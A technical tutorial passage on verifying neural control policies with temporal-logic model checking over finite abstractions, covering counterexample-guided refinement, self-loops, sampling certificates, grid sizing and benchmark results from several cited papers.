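The next example checks the response requirement that whenever x is above 0.95, it eventually falls to 0.95 or below. Runs can start anywhere between −1 and 1, and D is split at 0.95 into D′ and a small cell E. The successors of E lie between 0.49 and 0.9, so E has edges only to C and D′. The automaton can enter state 1 only after reading E. The next cell is then C or D′, where x is at most 0.95, so the automaton has no move from state 1. The product therefore has no accepting cycle, and the requirement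 holds.

This requirement also passes with the original starting interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but only trivially, because the highest successor of D′ is 0.89 and so no path reaches E. A pass for "whenever p, eventually q" means little if p never happens, so it helps to check separately whether any path reaches a cell where p can be true.

### A pass for "eventually" implies a deadline

If the response requirement passes on an abstraction with N cells, the proof also guarantees that q occurs within N steps of any visit to a cell where p may hold. A path that avoided the q-cells for longer would have to repeat a cell, and repeating that loop forever would violate the requirement.

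A finite conservative abstraction therefore cannot prove an "eventually" requirement if no fixed number of steps is enough for every run of the real system to meet it. Consider the running example without noise, where runs start above 0 and no higher than 0.5. The policy does nothing in this range, so x grows by a fifth per step and eventually exceeds 0.5 on every run. This takes 35 steps from 0.001 and 72 from 0.000001, and the number grows without limit as the start approaches 0. However many cells the abstraction has, some run stays at or below 0.5 long enough to visit the same cell twice. The checker then reports a false alarm, a loop that no real run can follow forever. Using more cells only increases the number of steps needed to produce it.

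### What the check costs

If the formula has length n, the violation automaton has at most 2^O(n) states. The product is at most that many times larger than the abstraction, and the search takes time proportional to the size of the product. Vardi gives the total time as

O(|abstraction| · 2^O(n)),

where the size of the abstraction includes its edges. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so a method that is polynomial in the length of the formula is unlikely to exist.

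The negated formula determines the size of the automaton. "Visit all ten regions" is the conjunction F q₁ and … and F q₁₀. A path violates it by missing at least one region, and ten automaton states are enough to detect this, one for each region that the path might miss. The automaton is larger if the requirement is "if the vehicle visits all ten regions, it also reaches the charger". A violating path must then visit all ten regions, so the automaton must keep track of which ones remain, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

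Kupferman writes that the exponential growth in the formula rarely appears in practice, and that LTL model checking is hard because its running time also grows linearly with the size of the system, which is usually much larger than the formula. For neural policies, the system's size is the number of cells and edges, which grows quickly with the dimension of the state.

In the measurements of Peper and colleagues, checking time grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. Their abstraction for mountain car, a benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, has 10,000 cells and about 46,000 edges when built with boxes, and checking it took 0.16 seconds. The abstraction for the vehicle has 216,000 cells and about 2.1 million edges, 45 times as many, and checking it took 7.4 seconds, 47 times as long. The close match between these ratios is partly luck, since a linear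 test system with slightly fewer edges than mountain car took 0.24 seconds. When they used polytopes for the vehicle's successor sets, building the abstraction took 162 seconds and checking it took 8.

The checker can generate the product's pairs as the search reaches them and stop at the first violation, rather than building the whole product in advance. This saves memory and often time.

### What a pass means

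A pass proves that every run from the initial states satisfies the formula, over unlimited time and for every noise sequence within the bounds. The proof holds for the given environment model and policy network. Retraining the policy changes the successor sets, so the proof no longer applies.

The formula also describes only the moments at which the model takes a step. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)*, consider this one of the most important ways that abstracting a continuous-time system loses information. Peper and colleagues' vehicle moves 2.5 units per step and has to stay more than 5 units from an obstacle's centre. Two successive positions can both satisfy this while the straight line between them passes up to 0.16 units inside the forbidden circle. Requiring a distance of more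 than 5.16 units at each step would prevent this. The effect is tiny in cruise control, where a constant acceleration of 1 metre per second squared during each tenth of a second lets the gap between the cars dip at most 1.25 millimetres below the lower of two successive values.

Pruekprasert and Eberhart instead label whole time intervals. A predicate can hold throughout an interval, only at its beginning, only at its end, or at no point in it. They build a Büchi automaton that reads these labels. The method assumes that each predicate changes at most once per interval and that no two change in the same interval, which short enough intervals can often ensure. It excludes the "next" operator because continuous time has no next moment.

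### What a failure means

A failure shows only that some path of cells violates the labelled formula. The violation may be spurious, and the checker's output does not show whether it is. On the four cells of the running example, "x always stays below 0.6" fails with the path C, D, and this violation is real because the state can go from 0.5 to 0.7. "x is always at most 0.9" fails with the same path because D contains states above 0.9, but this violation is spurious because no real run goes above 0.875.

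Peper and colleagues twice describe satisfaction on the abstraction as equivalent to satisfaction on the real system, which would make every failure on the abstraction a real violation. This is a slip, since they also discuss false alarms at length.

If the negated requirement passes its own check, every real run violates the original requirement. But the negated requirement often fails too. For example, the negation of "x always stays below 0.6" is that every run eventually reaches 0.6, but a run that starts at 0 and has no noise stays at 0 forever. When neither check passes, the remaining evidence is the reported path.

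## When the check fails: telling real violations from false alarms

A reported path is only a sequence of cells P₀, P₁, P₂, …, so the next task is to find out whether a real run can visit them in that order. Let R₀ be the set of initial states in P₀, and compute

Rₖ = Pₖ ∩ F(Rₖ₋₁).

Rₖ contains every state that a real run can occupy at step k after passing through the earlier cells. If some Rₖ is empty, no real run follows the path, so the path is spurious. Peper and colleagues describe this test for systems without noise. It also works for systems with noise because F covers every allowed noise value.

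Suppose an engineer has built the four-cell abstraction of the running example by bounding the policy and the environment separately. Cell D, from 0.5 to 1, then appears to have successors from −0.1 to 1.3, so it gets an edge to Out. The checker reports the path C, D, Out. The test gives:

| Step | Cell | Successors of the previous set | Real states left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | – | 0 to 0.5 |
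| 1 | D | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 2 | Out | 0.4 to 0.84 | None |

The path is spurious, and so is its last edge, since even the whole of D has successors only from 0.4 to 0.9.

### The test when the policy is a network

For a neural policy, each row of such a table takes another solver query to check whether some state in Rₖ₋₁, with allowed d and w, has a successor in Pₖ. The constraints are the same as for the successor sets. But Rₖ can be a union of many polytopes, and a program that encloses them in a single polytope may include states that no run reaches. The path is still certain to be spurious if the resulting set is empty, but it may be real or spurious if the set is non-empty.

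Loose bounds are often good enough here because the sets shrink along the path. Separate bounding gave a highest successor of 1.3 over D, but it gives 0.94 over the part from 0.5 to 0.7, which is enough to refute the path.

If the sets stay non-empty, the program can put the whole path into one query with a copy of the network for each step. This takes a lot of computation for long paths, but the cells limit each copy's inputs and so fix many of its neurons as on or off. A solution gives a starting state and a value of d and w for every step. Running the real policy on these values confirms the violation and guards against rounding errors in the solver.

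A real run can pass through the reported cells without violating the requirement. In the false alarm for "x is always at most 0.9", real runs go from C to D, but they arrive with x between 0.5 and 0.7. The last intersection must therefore be with the violating states in the final cell, not the whole cell.

A lasso takes more work to check because its loop repeats forever. If the sets become empty after some number of rounds, no run can follow the loop that long, so the lasso is spurious. To confirm a lasso, the program can require the state after one round to equal the state before it. With constant noise, that run repeats forever. For some lassos, both tests are inconclusive. One example is the earlier false alarm for noise-free runs that start just above 0. Every such run eventually exceeds 0.5, but after any number of rounds some have not yet done so.

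### Where to split

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) checks the abstraction, tests whether the reported path is real, and, if the path is spurious, changes the abstraction and checks again. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced CEGAR in 2000 for finite systems, and researchers later extended it to continuous ones.

The right change depends on why the path is spurious. Sometimes every edge matches a real transition, but no real run takes them all in sequence. The requirement that the state is never in B two steps after a visit to D failed for this reason. Real runs return from D to the top of C, but only states near the bottom of C can go on to B. Cutting C at 0.25 separates the two groups. D then leads only to the upper part of C, whose successors are all at least 0.2, and the requirement passes.

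The cell to split is the last one that real runs reach. Peper and colleagues' printed rule instead splits the next cell into a reachable part and the rest, which changes nothing because the reachable part is empty.

In other cases, an edge is spurious because the successor set was too loose, and cutting off the reachable part of a cell can then fail. In the path C, D, Out, this rule would cut D at 0.7 and, after the next false alarm, at 0.84. But separate bounding gives the cell from 0.7 to 0.84 a highest successor of 1.008, so it still has an edge to Out. Real runs can reach all of this cell, so it has no unreachable part to cut off.

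A more precise successor computation removes the edge directly. One MILP over D finds the true maximum of 0.9, and a second does the same for A on the negative side. The check then passes with the original four cells. An edge from P to Q can always be deleted once a solver proves that F(P) and Q do not intersect.

After a split, most of the abstraction stays valid. The program must compute successor sets for the new pieces, determine which pieces the old predecessors lead to, and assign labels and initial marks. If it has stored the predecessors' successor sets, it can update the predecessors' transitions without querying the network again. It then reruns the temporal check on the new graph.

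Refinement can also target the network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a method that merges neurons to make a smaller network, verifies the smaller network, and refines it if the counterexample is spurious. Bacci and Parker split cells during exploration, without waiting for a counterexample. Jin, Tian and colleagues use refinement during training in *Trainify*.

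### Removing the false alarm by splitting alone

If the engineer keeps the cheap separate bounds, splitting can still prove the running example safe. For a cell from a to b, with a at least 0.6, these bounds give a highest successor of

1.2b − (a − 0.6) + 0.1.

This is at most 1 when a ≥ 1.2b − 0.3. Starting from b = 1, the lowest possible cut is at 0.9. Using 0.9 as the next b gives 0.78, and then 0.636. The remaining cell needs no further cut:

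| Cell | Highest successor, bounded separately | True highest successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.636 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| 0.636 to 0.78 | 1 | 0.856 |
| 0.78 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The bounds are still loose in all four cells, but they no longer cross the limit. Together with A, B, C and Out, these make eight cells, and no path leads above 1. Cell A still has a spurious edge to the states below −1, so a full proof with these bounds also needs the mirror-image cuts. That makes 11 cells in all, compared with 21 for a uniform grid.

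The exact positions of the cuts matter little. Repeatedly halving whichever cell still has an edge to Out gives cuts at 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, which work equally well.

### Refinement may never finish

In a finite system, refinement stops at the latest when every cell contains a single state. With real-valued states it may never stop, because a cell can always be cut again. For example, no finite abstraction can prove that the noise-free runs from just above 0 all exceed 0.5, so the program could keep cutting cells near 0 forever. Practical tools therefore limit the number of splits or the cell size, and report "unknown" when they reach the limit.

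Refinement can also be slow where it does help. Peper and colleagues took the cells that truly satisfy the requirement and measured the share that the checker could verify. For their mountain-car policy, a small neural network, refinement raised this share from 8% to 43%, starting from 400 cells built with boxes. This took 77 minutes and about 6,500 cells, whereas a uniform grid of 10,000 cells took a fifth of a second to build and reached 84%. For the vehicle, refinement nearly doubled the number of cells from 8,000, but the share fell from 9.4% to 4.5% with boxes and barely changed with polytopes. Splitting cells cannot invalidate a sound proof, but splitting unverified ones can lower the share because it counts cells regardless of size. Peper and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to self-loops.

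### Self-loops and liveness

The checker can follow a cell's self-loop for ever, even if every real run soon leaves the cell. This defeats proofs of "eventually" requirements.

Take the cell from 0.88 to 1 in the running example, and the requirement that whenever x is above 0.88, it eventually falls to 0.88 or below. Runs may start anywhere between −1 and 1. The self-loop is a real edge, since x = 1 can move to 0.9. To see how long a run can stay, start with S₀ equal to the whole cell and compute

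Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ F(Sₖ).

The highest successor of 1 is 0.9, of 0.9 is 0.88, and of 0.88 is 0.876. The surviving set therefore shrinks from 0.88–1 to 0.88–0.9, then to the single point 0.88, and is then empty. No noise sequence can keep the state in the cell for more than three consecutive steps.

The cell from 0.75 to 1 behaves differently. With d = −0.1 and w = 0.1 at every step, the state x = 0.875 produces a reading of 0.775 and an action of −0.275, so the next state is

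1.05 − 0.275 + 0.1 = 0.875.

The surviving sets shrink towards the interval from 0.75 to 0.875 but never become empty. The loop is real, so no amount of splitting can remove it.

Deleting the self-loop is not always sound, even when the surviving set becomes empty. Peper and colleagues delete it without restricting the formula. Suppose that whenever x is above 0.88, it must be at most 0.88 one step later. The move from 1 to 0.9 violates this requirement, but an abstraction without the self-loop would pass.

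Deletion is sound for formulas that do not use "next", because their truth value is the same whether a run has the same labels for three steps in a row or just one. A real run that spends three steps in the cell therefore matches a path that spends one step there and leaves. The requirements in Peper and colleagues' experiments use only "until" and "eventually", so deletion is sound for them.

For formulas with "next", the engineer can keep the loop and tell the checker to ignore paths that stay in the cell for ever. In LTL, this means checking

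G F (outside the cell) implies φ

in place of the requirement φ. Alternatively, three copies of the cell in a chain can replace it, with every incoming edge leading to the first copy and every exit available from each. That preserves the one-step moves and the limit of three steps.

Removing loops helped some of Peper and colleagues' abstractions much more than others. For the vehicle, the share of cells verified rose from 19.5% to 40.1% with polytope successor sets, but only from 19.2% to 19.6% with boxes. For mountain car with boxes, the share rose from 83.6% to 89.5%.

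### Sampling certificates

Peper and colleagues also offer a less computationally demanding way to justify deleting a loop. A program draws N starting states uniformly from the cell and simulates each for up to K steps. Let q be the true share of starts that leave the cell within K steps. If q were below γ^(1/N), the chance that all N runs leave would be qᴺ, which is less than γ. If all N runs do leave, the resulting certificate is that q is at least γ^(1/N), with confidence 1 − γ.

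In the vehicle example, all 100 sampled runs leave within 10 steps, and γ is 0.1. The guaranteed share is 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 0.977. The printed value of 0.79 comes from using the number of steps in the exponent (1/10) instead of the number of runs (1/100). The experiments use the correct exponent.

Even the corrected figure allows 2.3% of the starts to stay in the cell, whereas a model-checking proof needs every start to leave. In the noise-free running example, the state x = 0 stays in the cell from 0 to 0.5 forever. The experiments use 469 runs of 50 steps. Only about one start in 9,100 is close enough to 0 to remain in the cell for all 50 steps, so there is a 95% chance that all the sampled runs leave and the program deletes a real loop.

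Noise widens the gap because the certificate relies on samples of likely behaviour, while the proof must cover the worst case. In the cell from 0.75 to 1, constant extreme noise can hold the state at 0.875. If a simulator draws d and w independently and uniformly from their ranges, the chance of staying in the cell for one step is at most 28% from any start, and at most 21% for each step after that. Fewer than one run in four million stays for ten steps. A sample of 100 runs would almost certainly support deleting the loop, and the checker could then prove that x always falls back to 0.75, which is false. Drawing more samples does not fix this, because a sound certificate requires a search for the worst noise, like the one in the surviving-set computation.

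The confidence level also applies to each loop separately. The vehicle abstraction has about 2,400 self-loops when built with boxes. Dividing the allowed error among their certificates would give 99% confidence in all of them together, but would raise the number of runs per loop from 469 to about 1,230. That many runs is practical, but the result is still a statistical claim about sampled starting states.

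### Predicate abstraction for neural action policies

The most developed refinement loop for neural policies comes from a group at Saarland University and works on discrete planning problems. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, describe a state by a list of bounded integers, such as the positions of blocks. The user supplies predicates, which are linear inequalities such as x ≤ y, and all states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. Each abstract state consists of the integer points in a polytope, and a new predicate splits every polytope that its boundary crosses.

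The program adds an edge if a solver finds a state in one cell where the policy picks an action that leads to the other cell. To use solvers built for neural networks, it first lets the integer variables take fractional values. If this easier problem has no solution, the edge does not exist. If the solution is fractional, the program branches, for example into x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4, until it finds an integer solution or rules one out.

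This early version assumed that each action has one outcome, and a person had to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates with a refinement loop that handles actions with several possible outcomes. Vinzent and colleagues distinguish two causes of false alarms: the environment may not allow the sequence of actions, or it may allow the sequence but the policy would choose a different action at some step.

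The loop first tests whether the sequence is possible in the environment, without the network, because this takes little computation. If it is possible, the solver returns one concrete run, and the program evaluates the policy at each state in that run. Suppose the path requires the policy to move a block, but at state s in the run the policy does something else. The edge exists because the policy does move the block at another state in the same cell, called the witness. The program adds inequalities that separate s from the witness and translates them backwards through the earlier actions. For example, if an action adds 1 to v, then v < 5 after the action means v < 4 before it. The refined abstraction can then track the distinction along the path.

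Testing one run can miss a violation that starts from another state. The search is still complete, because there are finitely many states and every refinement separates at least two that shared a cell. The program therefore never needs a query with several copies of the network.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies for stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles and delivering packages by truck. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Within 12 hours per policy, their program proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, leaving 7 undecided. The successful proofs took from 9 seconds to almost 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv also found violations in the 6 unsafe policies and was faster on three of them, but it proved no policy safe. The program used a simple estimate of the distance to an unsafe state to choose which abstract states to explore first, and it solved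 seven fewer problems without that estimate.

Separating s from the witness is a crude way to find where the policy's decision changes, since the two states may differ in variables that don't affect the decision. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues used a solver to identify the variables that affect the decision and split only on those. They also tried placing the split closer to the estimated decision boundary. Both ideas sometimes sped up the search, but no version was best overall.

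A policy can also be proved safe only because it gets stuck before reaching an unsafe state. The policies in these tests could choose an action that was impossible in the current state, which ended the run. When Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, restricted the choice to possible actions, one sliding-tile policy that had counted as safe turned out to be unsafe.

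Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the loop to actions with random outcomes. The probability of reaching an unsafe state must now stay below a limit, so a counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Such a set can be spurious even if every path in it is real, because the paths may need different starting states. When they do, the program splits the starting states.

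It narrowed the worst-case failure probability to a range no wider than 0.05 on 16 of 32 problems, such as 0.37 to 0.41 for one block-stacking policy. Five other problems ended with ranges narrower than 0.3. Only one of the general probabilistic model checkers in the comparison finished any of the problems, and it finished one.

The policies in this line of work receive the exact state, so the method covers uncertain action outcomes but not observation noise. Its termination proofs also require a finite state space, and the 2026 paper leaves continuous state variables to future work.

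## How finely to divide the state space: precision against cost

Refinement starts from an initial division of the state space, and how fine it is largely determines whether the computation finishes. Finer cells give tighter proofs, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With noise, the number of edges grows even faster.

### Counting cells and edges

Dividing the range of each of n state variables into c intervals gives a grid of cⁿ cells. In the running example, four cells are enough to prove that x stays between −1 and 1 if the successor sets are exact. Bounding the policy and the environment separately requires 20 equal cells, or 10 if the cuts are well placed. This difference hardly matters in one dimension, but with six variables, four intervals per variable give 4,096 cells and 20 give 64 million.

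To count edges, start with one dimension and cells of width h. The successor set of a cell is an interval of width ah + r, where a is the factor by which the dynamics stretch the cell and r is the spread that noise adds. An interval of width s, placed at random on the grid, touches s/h + 1 cells on average. The average number of successors per cell is therefore

1 + a + r/h.

Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, prove the general version for box-shaped cells:

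E = ∏ᵢ (1/ηᵢ)(pᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼηⱼ).

Here ηᵢ is the cell's width in dimension i, and pᵢ is the spread from noise in that dimension. Aᵢⱼ measures how much a cell's width in dimension j spreads its successors along dimension i, with 1 added when i = j. Weber and colleagues use abstractions to design controllers, so their E counts the successors under one fixed control input. The same count works for a given policy if A and p describe the closed loop.

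Without noise, every pᵢ is zero, and shrinking all the widths by the same factor leaves E unchanged, so the number of edges grows like the number of cells, as h⁻ⁿ. If noise acts in every dimension, E also grows like h⁻ⁿ, and the number of edges grows like h⁻²ⁿ. In six dimensions, halving the cell width then multiplies the number of cells by 64 and the number of edges by up to 4,096. If noise acts in only k of the n dimensions, the number of edges grows like h⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾.

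Observation noise adds fewer successors when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. In the cruise-control problem of Bacci and colleagues, a wrong reading can only change which of two accelerations the policy picks, so it at most doubles the number of successors, however small the cells are.

In the running example, noise widens the successor set by 0.2 where the policy is inactive and by 0.4 where it always acts. The formula gives an average of 1.7 + 0.3/h successors per cell over the cells from −1 to 1. The last two columns below show the highest value of x that each abstraction allows. The true limit is 0.875.

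| Cells | Width | Successors per cell | Edges | Limit with exact successor sets | Limit with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 9 | 1 | No proof |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 94 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 31.7 | 6,340 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 301.7 | 603,400 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The successor and edge counts are predictions for exact successor sets. Counting by hand gives 10 edges for the first grid and 98 for the second, so the formula is close even for coarse grids.

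The last refinement multiplies the number of edges by 95 but improves the limit by only 0.004. Once cells are much narrower than the spread from noise, the noise determines nearly all of the successor set, and splitting cells further gains little. Very small cells are useful only where the requirement leaves almost no margin.

The two kinds of growth combine when six independent copies of the running example are treated as one system. The graph has about 600,000 edges with four intervals per variable and about 7 × 10¹¹ with 20. At the speed Peper and colleagues checked their vehicle abstraction, checking the larger graph would take about four weeks, if it fitted in memory.

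Six independent loops can be checked one at a time, so there is no need to build that graph. Real systems often have some of this independence. In a six-variable cruise-control benchmark, each variable's update depends on only two or three others. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports that leaving the irrelevant equations out of each optimisation problem cut the running time from 186 seconds to 12.

### Size, shape, accuracy and time step

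Engineers can make an abstraction more precise by using smaller cells, changing the cells' shape, computing successors more accurately, or changing the length of the time step. These methods require different amounts of computation.

Accurate bounds matter most when cells are wide. In the running example, separate bounding overestimates the highest successor by the width of the cell, so with 200 cells this faster method is almost as good as the exact one. That favours separate bounding in one dimension. In six dimensions, going from four intervals per dimension to 20 multiplies the number of cells by 15,625, so exact computation on the coarser grid could be the better choice even if it takes thousands of times longer per cell.

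*Closing the Loop* measures a similar tradeoff between precision and computation time on a vehicle benchmark. A more careful relaxation of the vehicle's equations made the set of possible states after 15 steps 3.3 times smaller, but took seven times as long to compute.

The best shape depends on the noise. Suppose noise spreads the successors by 0.01 in one variable and by 1 in another, and the dynamics neither stretch nor mix the two. Square cells with sides of 0.1 have on average

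(2 + 0.01/0.1)(2 + 1/0.1) = 25.2

successors. Cells of the same area with sides of 0.01 and 1 have only 3 × 3 = 9. The number of cells is the same, but the graph has almost two thirds fewer edges.

Weber and colleagues automate this choice by fixing the volume of a cell and searching for the widths that minimise E. The problem is convex in the logarithms of the widths, though not in the widths themselves, so a standard solver can find the best shape. A unique best shape exists whenever every state variable has some measurement error. However, the shape with the fewest edges does not always give the best proof, because a cell of width 1 may straddle the boundary of an unsafe region that a narrower cell would avoid.

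Cells can also be polytopes with slanted faces instead of boxes. In work on randomised policies, Bacci aligned a template with the network's decision boundary to keep the number of cells low. One slanted face can separate "brake" from "accelerate", where boxes would need many small cells along the boundary.

A shorter time step gives process noise less time to act, so each cell has fewer successors. But a run of a given duration then takes more steps, and at each step the abstraction discards the state's position within its cell. A short step can also leave the state in the same cell, which creates a self-loop that can prevent proofs of "eventually" requirements.

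Mountain car shows the second problem. The car's position ranges over 1.8 units and changes by at most 0.07 per step. With 20 intervals for the position, each cell is 0.09 wide, so the car can never cross a cell in one step. Peper and colleagues found that 66% of the cells in that grid had self-loops, and the checker verified only 8% of the cells that truly satisfy the requirement. With 100 intervals per variable, each cell is 0.018 wide in position. In that grid, 4% of the cells had self-loops, and the checker verified 84% of the cells that truly satisfy the requirement.

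An engineer can lengthen the step without changing the system by analysing several steps as one, but the program then needs a copy of the network and the dynamics for each original step. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, *Polyhedral Enclosures* compares its tool, OvertPoly, with an older, more precise tool, OVERTVerify. OVERTVerify exceeded three hours when it analysed three steps jointly. OvertPoly stayed under three hours even with 20 steps, though by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger.

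### Unbounded safety in the 2021 experiments

The experiments of Bacci and colleagues were the state of the art for unbounded safety in 2021. They varied the template, the noise and the time step, but not cell size directly, because their polyhedra grow from the initial states. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other problems. Each policy had a time limit of 300 seconds on a four-core desktop computer.

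Dividing the average running time by the average number of polyhedra gives a rough time per polyhedron. This is an overestimate because the program also computed polyhedra that it later discarded as redundant.

| Problem | State variables | Template directions | Proved safe | Time per polyhedron kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 2 | 4 | 11 of 11 | 0.08 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 2 | 8 | 11 of 11 | 0.11 s |
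| Cruise control, exact observations | 6 | 8 | 20 of 22 | 0.28 s |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | 6 | 8 | 5 of 22 | 0.37 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | 4 | 8 | 4 of 6 | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | 4 | 8 | 3 of 6 | 1.4 s |

The bouncing ball starts 7 to 10 metres up and almost at rest, and the policy can add 4 metres per second to its downward speed. Boxes and octagons both work as templates here. Octagons needed 14% fewer polyhedra, but each polyhedron took 36% longer to process, so the total time rose from 40 seconds with boxes to 47 with octagons.

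For cruise control, neither standard template produced a proof. Boxes include crashes that cannot actually happen. Octagons avoid the crash state, but they move along the road with the cars, so the search keeps reaching new states and never finishes. The lead car starts somewhere in a 10-metre stretch and moves 2.8 metres per step, so after four steps it has left that stretch completely.

The custom template drops the absolute positions, which in effect removes dimensions. Since the lead car's speed is constant, the gap and the controlled car's speed and acceleration are enough to predict every quantity in the requirement. The acceleration takes only two values after the first step, so a grid with 100 intervals each for gap and speed would have 20,000 cells. A grid over all six variables with 20 intervals each has 64 million cells. At 0.28 seconds per cell, computing its successor sets on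 one such machine would take almost seven months.

The starting conditions printed in the paper cannot be right. The paper lists starting gaps of 30 to 50 metres, with the controlled car travelling 8 metres per second faster than the lead car. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the controlled car would close about 32 metres of the gap before matching the lead car's speed. Every policy would therefore crash from a gap of 30 metres, yet 20 policies passed. The experiments presumably used a different starting region or speed.

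The number of proofs fell from 20 to 5 under observation noise, but the other policies may still be safe, because the program may have run out of time or stopped at a false crash. The paper does not separate these two cases among the 17 unproved policies. A concrete sequence of reading errors that leads to a crash would prove that a policy is unsafe.

Cart-pole took the longest per polyhedron, although it has fewer variables than cruise control. Bacci and colleagues write that running time increases with the number of variables, but here the nonlinear equations probably matter more, because the lookup tables used for them add many 0/1 variables to every optimisation problem. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed on every cart-pole policy. The template that worked was an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

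The researchers checked all six cart-pole policies with time steps of 0.001 and 0.02 seconds. With the shorter step, the successful proofs needed about a quarter as many steps and a seventh as many polyhedra. However, the time step is also the interval at which the policy acts, so the policy corrects the cart 1,000 times per second with the shorter step and only 50 times with the longer one. A proof for the faster loop does not apply to a robot that runs the slower one.

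### Temporal logic in the 2026 tutorial

Peper and colleagues check LTL formulas on three noise-free systems. The first is a stable two-dimensional linear system, which must stay within bounds until it comes within 2 units of its resting point. The second is mountain car, where a small neural policy must eventually drive the car to the top of the hill. The third is the vehicle steered by a hand-written controller, which must avoid an obstacle until it reaches a goal.

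Every cell counts as a possible start, so the result is a share of cells instead of a single yes or no. Of the cells that truly satisfy the formula, the last column below gives the share that the checker could verify. A denser grid provided the estimate of which cells satisfy it.

| System | Cells | Successor sets | Successors per cell | Build time | Check time | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
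| Stable linear | 10,000 | Boxes | 4.1 | 0.14 s | 0.24 s | 93% |
| Stable linear | 10,000 | Polytopes | 3.6 | 1.0 s | 0.16 s | 94% |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | Boxes | 4.6 | 0.18 s | 0.16 s | 84% |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | Polytopes | 4.4 | 2.5 s | 0.26 s | 89% |
| Vehicle | 216,000 | Boxes | 9.6 | 9.1 s | 7.4 s | 22% |
| Vehicle | 216,000 | Polytopes | 8.7 | 162 s | 7.9 s | 22% |

The tutorial's separate tests of self-loop removal start from slightly lower shares for the vehicle.

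The successor counts agree with the growth formula for systems without noise. When the vehicle's grid went from 20 to 60 intervals per variable, the number of cells rose 27-fold, but the average number of successors computed with boxes only rose from 8.9 to 9.6. If noise could shift each position by up to 0.5 units and the heading by up to 0.05 radians, and the noise-free spread is similar in all three dimensions, the formula predicts about 15 successors per cell on the coarse grid and 37 on the fine one. Noisy systems would therefore have longer running times than those in the tutorial.

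The vehicle's share may be low because errors accumulate along paths in the abstraction. A path can restart anywhere in its cell at every step, which can add an error of up to one cell width each time. The vehicle needs 16 steps to travel 40 units, and the cells are up to 0.83 units wide, so the errors could total about 13 units, more than the obstacle's width of 10. The controller corrects part of this error, but many paths still hit the obstacle or miss the goal. In the stable linear system, each step shrinks distances by about 15%, so earlier errors fade.

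This also helps explain why polytopes, which enclose the successors more tightly than boxes, barely improved the vehicle's results before the removal of self-loops. They reduced the successors per cell by only 9%, and even sampling, which adds no spurious transitions, raised the share only to 27%. Most of the error probably came from discarding the position within each cell. Smaller cells helped more, raising the share with boxes from 9% on the coarse grid to 22% on the fine one.

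Mountain car, which has two state variables, is the only one of the three examples with a neural policy. The tutorial shows that LTL checking is fast at this size but includes no higher-dimensional example with a neural policy.

### Bounded reach-avoid with larger systems

Tools that follow one set of starting states for a fixed number of steps can handle more variables because they do not build a grid over the whole state space. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *Closing the Loop* (2026) check bounded reach-avoid requirements, in which the system must avoid the unsafe states at every step up to a limit T and reach a goal by then. They allow bounded process noise but do not check general LTL formulas, such as "always eventually return to the charger" or safety for all time.

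*Closing the Loop* uses a test for reaching the goal that is stricter than the requirement. The test passes only if the whole computed set lies inside the goal at a single step, whereas the requirement allows different runs to arrive at different steps. A policy can therefore fail the test even if every run reaches the goal.

The two tools, OvertPoly from 2025 and CLIPPER from 2026, have the following results on benchmarks from an annual verification competition:

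| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | OvertPoly | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | 12 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 562 s | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle steering to a goal | 4 | 50 | 3,941 s | 79 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Unsupported | 3.5 s |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 30 | Unsupported | 865 s |
| Navigation, adversarially trained policy | 4 | 30 | Unsupported | 106 s |
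| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsupported | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Unsupported | Inconclusive |

CLIPPER proved the requirements for six of the eight benchmarks where they hold. On the other four, it computed sets of reachable states. Computing them took 15 seconds for one of those four, an airplane with 12 variables, but the largest systems with a proof have six variables.

The number of variables predicts the running time poorly. Cruise control, with six variables, took half a second, while navigation, with four, took over 14 minutes. The running time depends heavily on the particular network. When *Polyhedral Enclosures* retrained the cart's policy with the same number of neurons, the time fell from 562 seconds to 2. Doubling the neurons per layer after that raised it only to 3 seconds. This is probably because a neuron adds much to the running time only if it can switch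 on or off within the set under analysis. In the vehicle's policy, CLIPPER found 7 such neurons out of 500 in its first pass.

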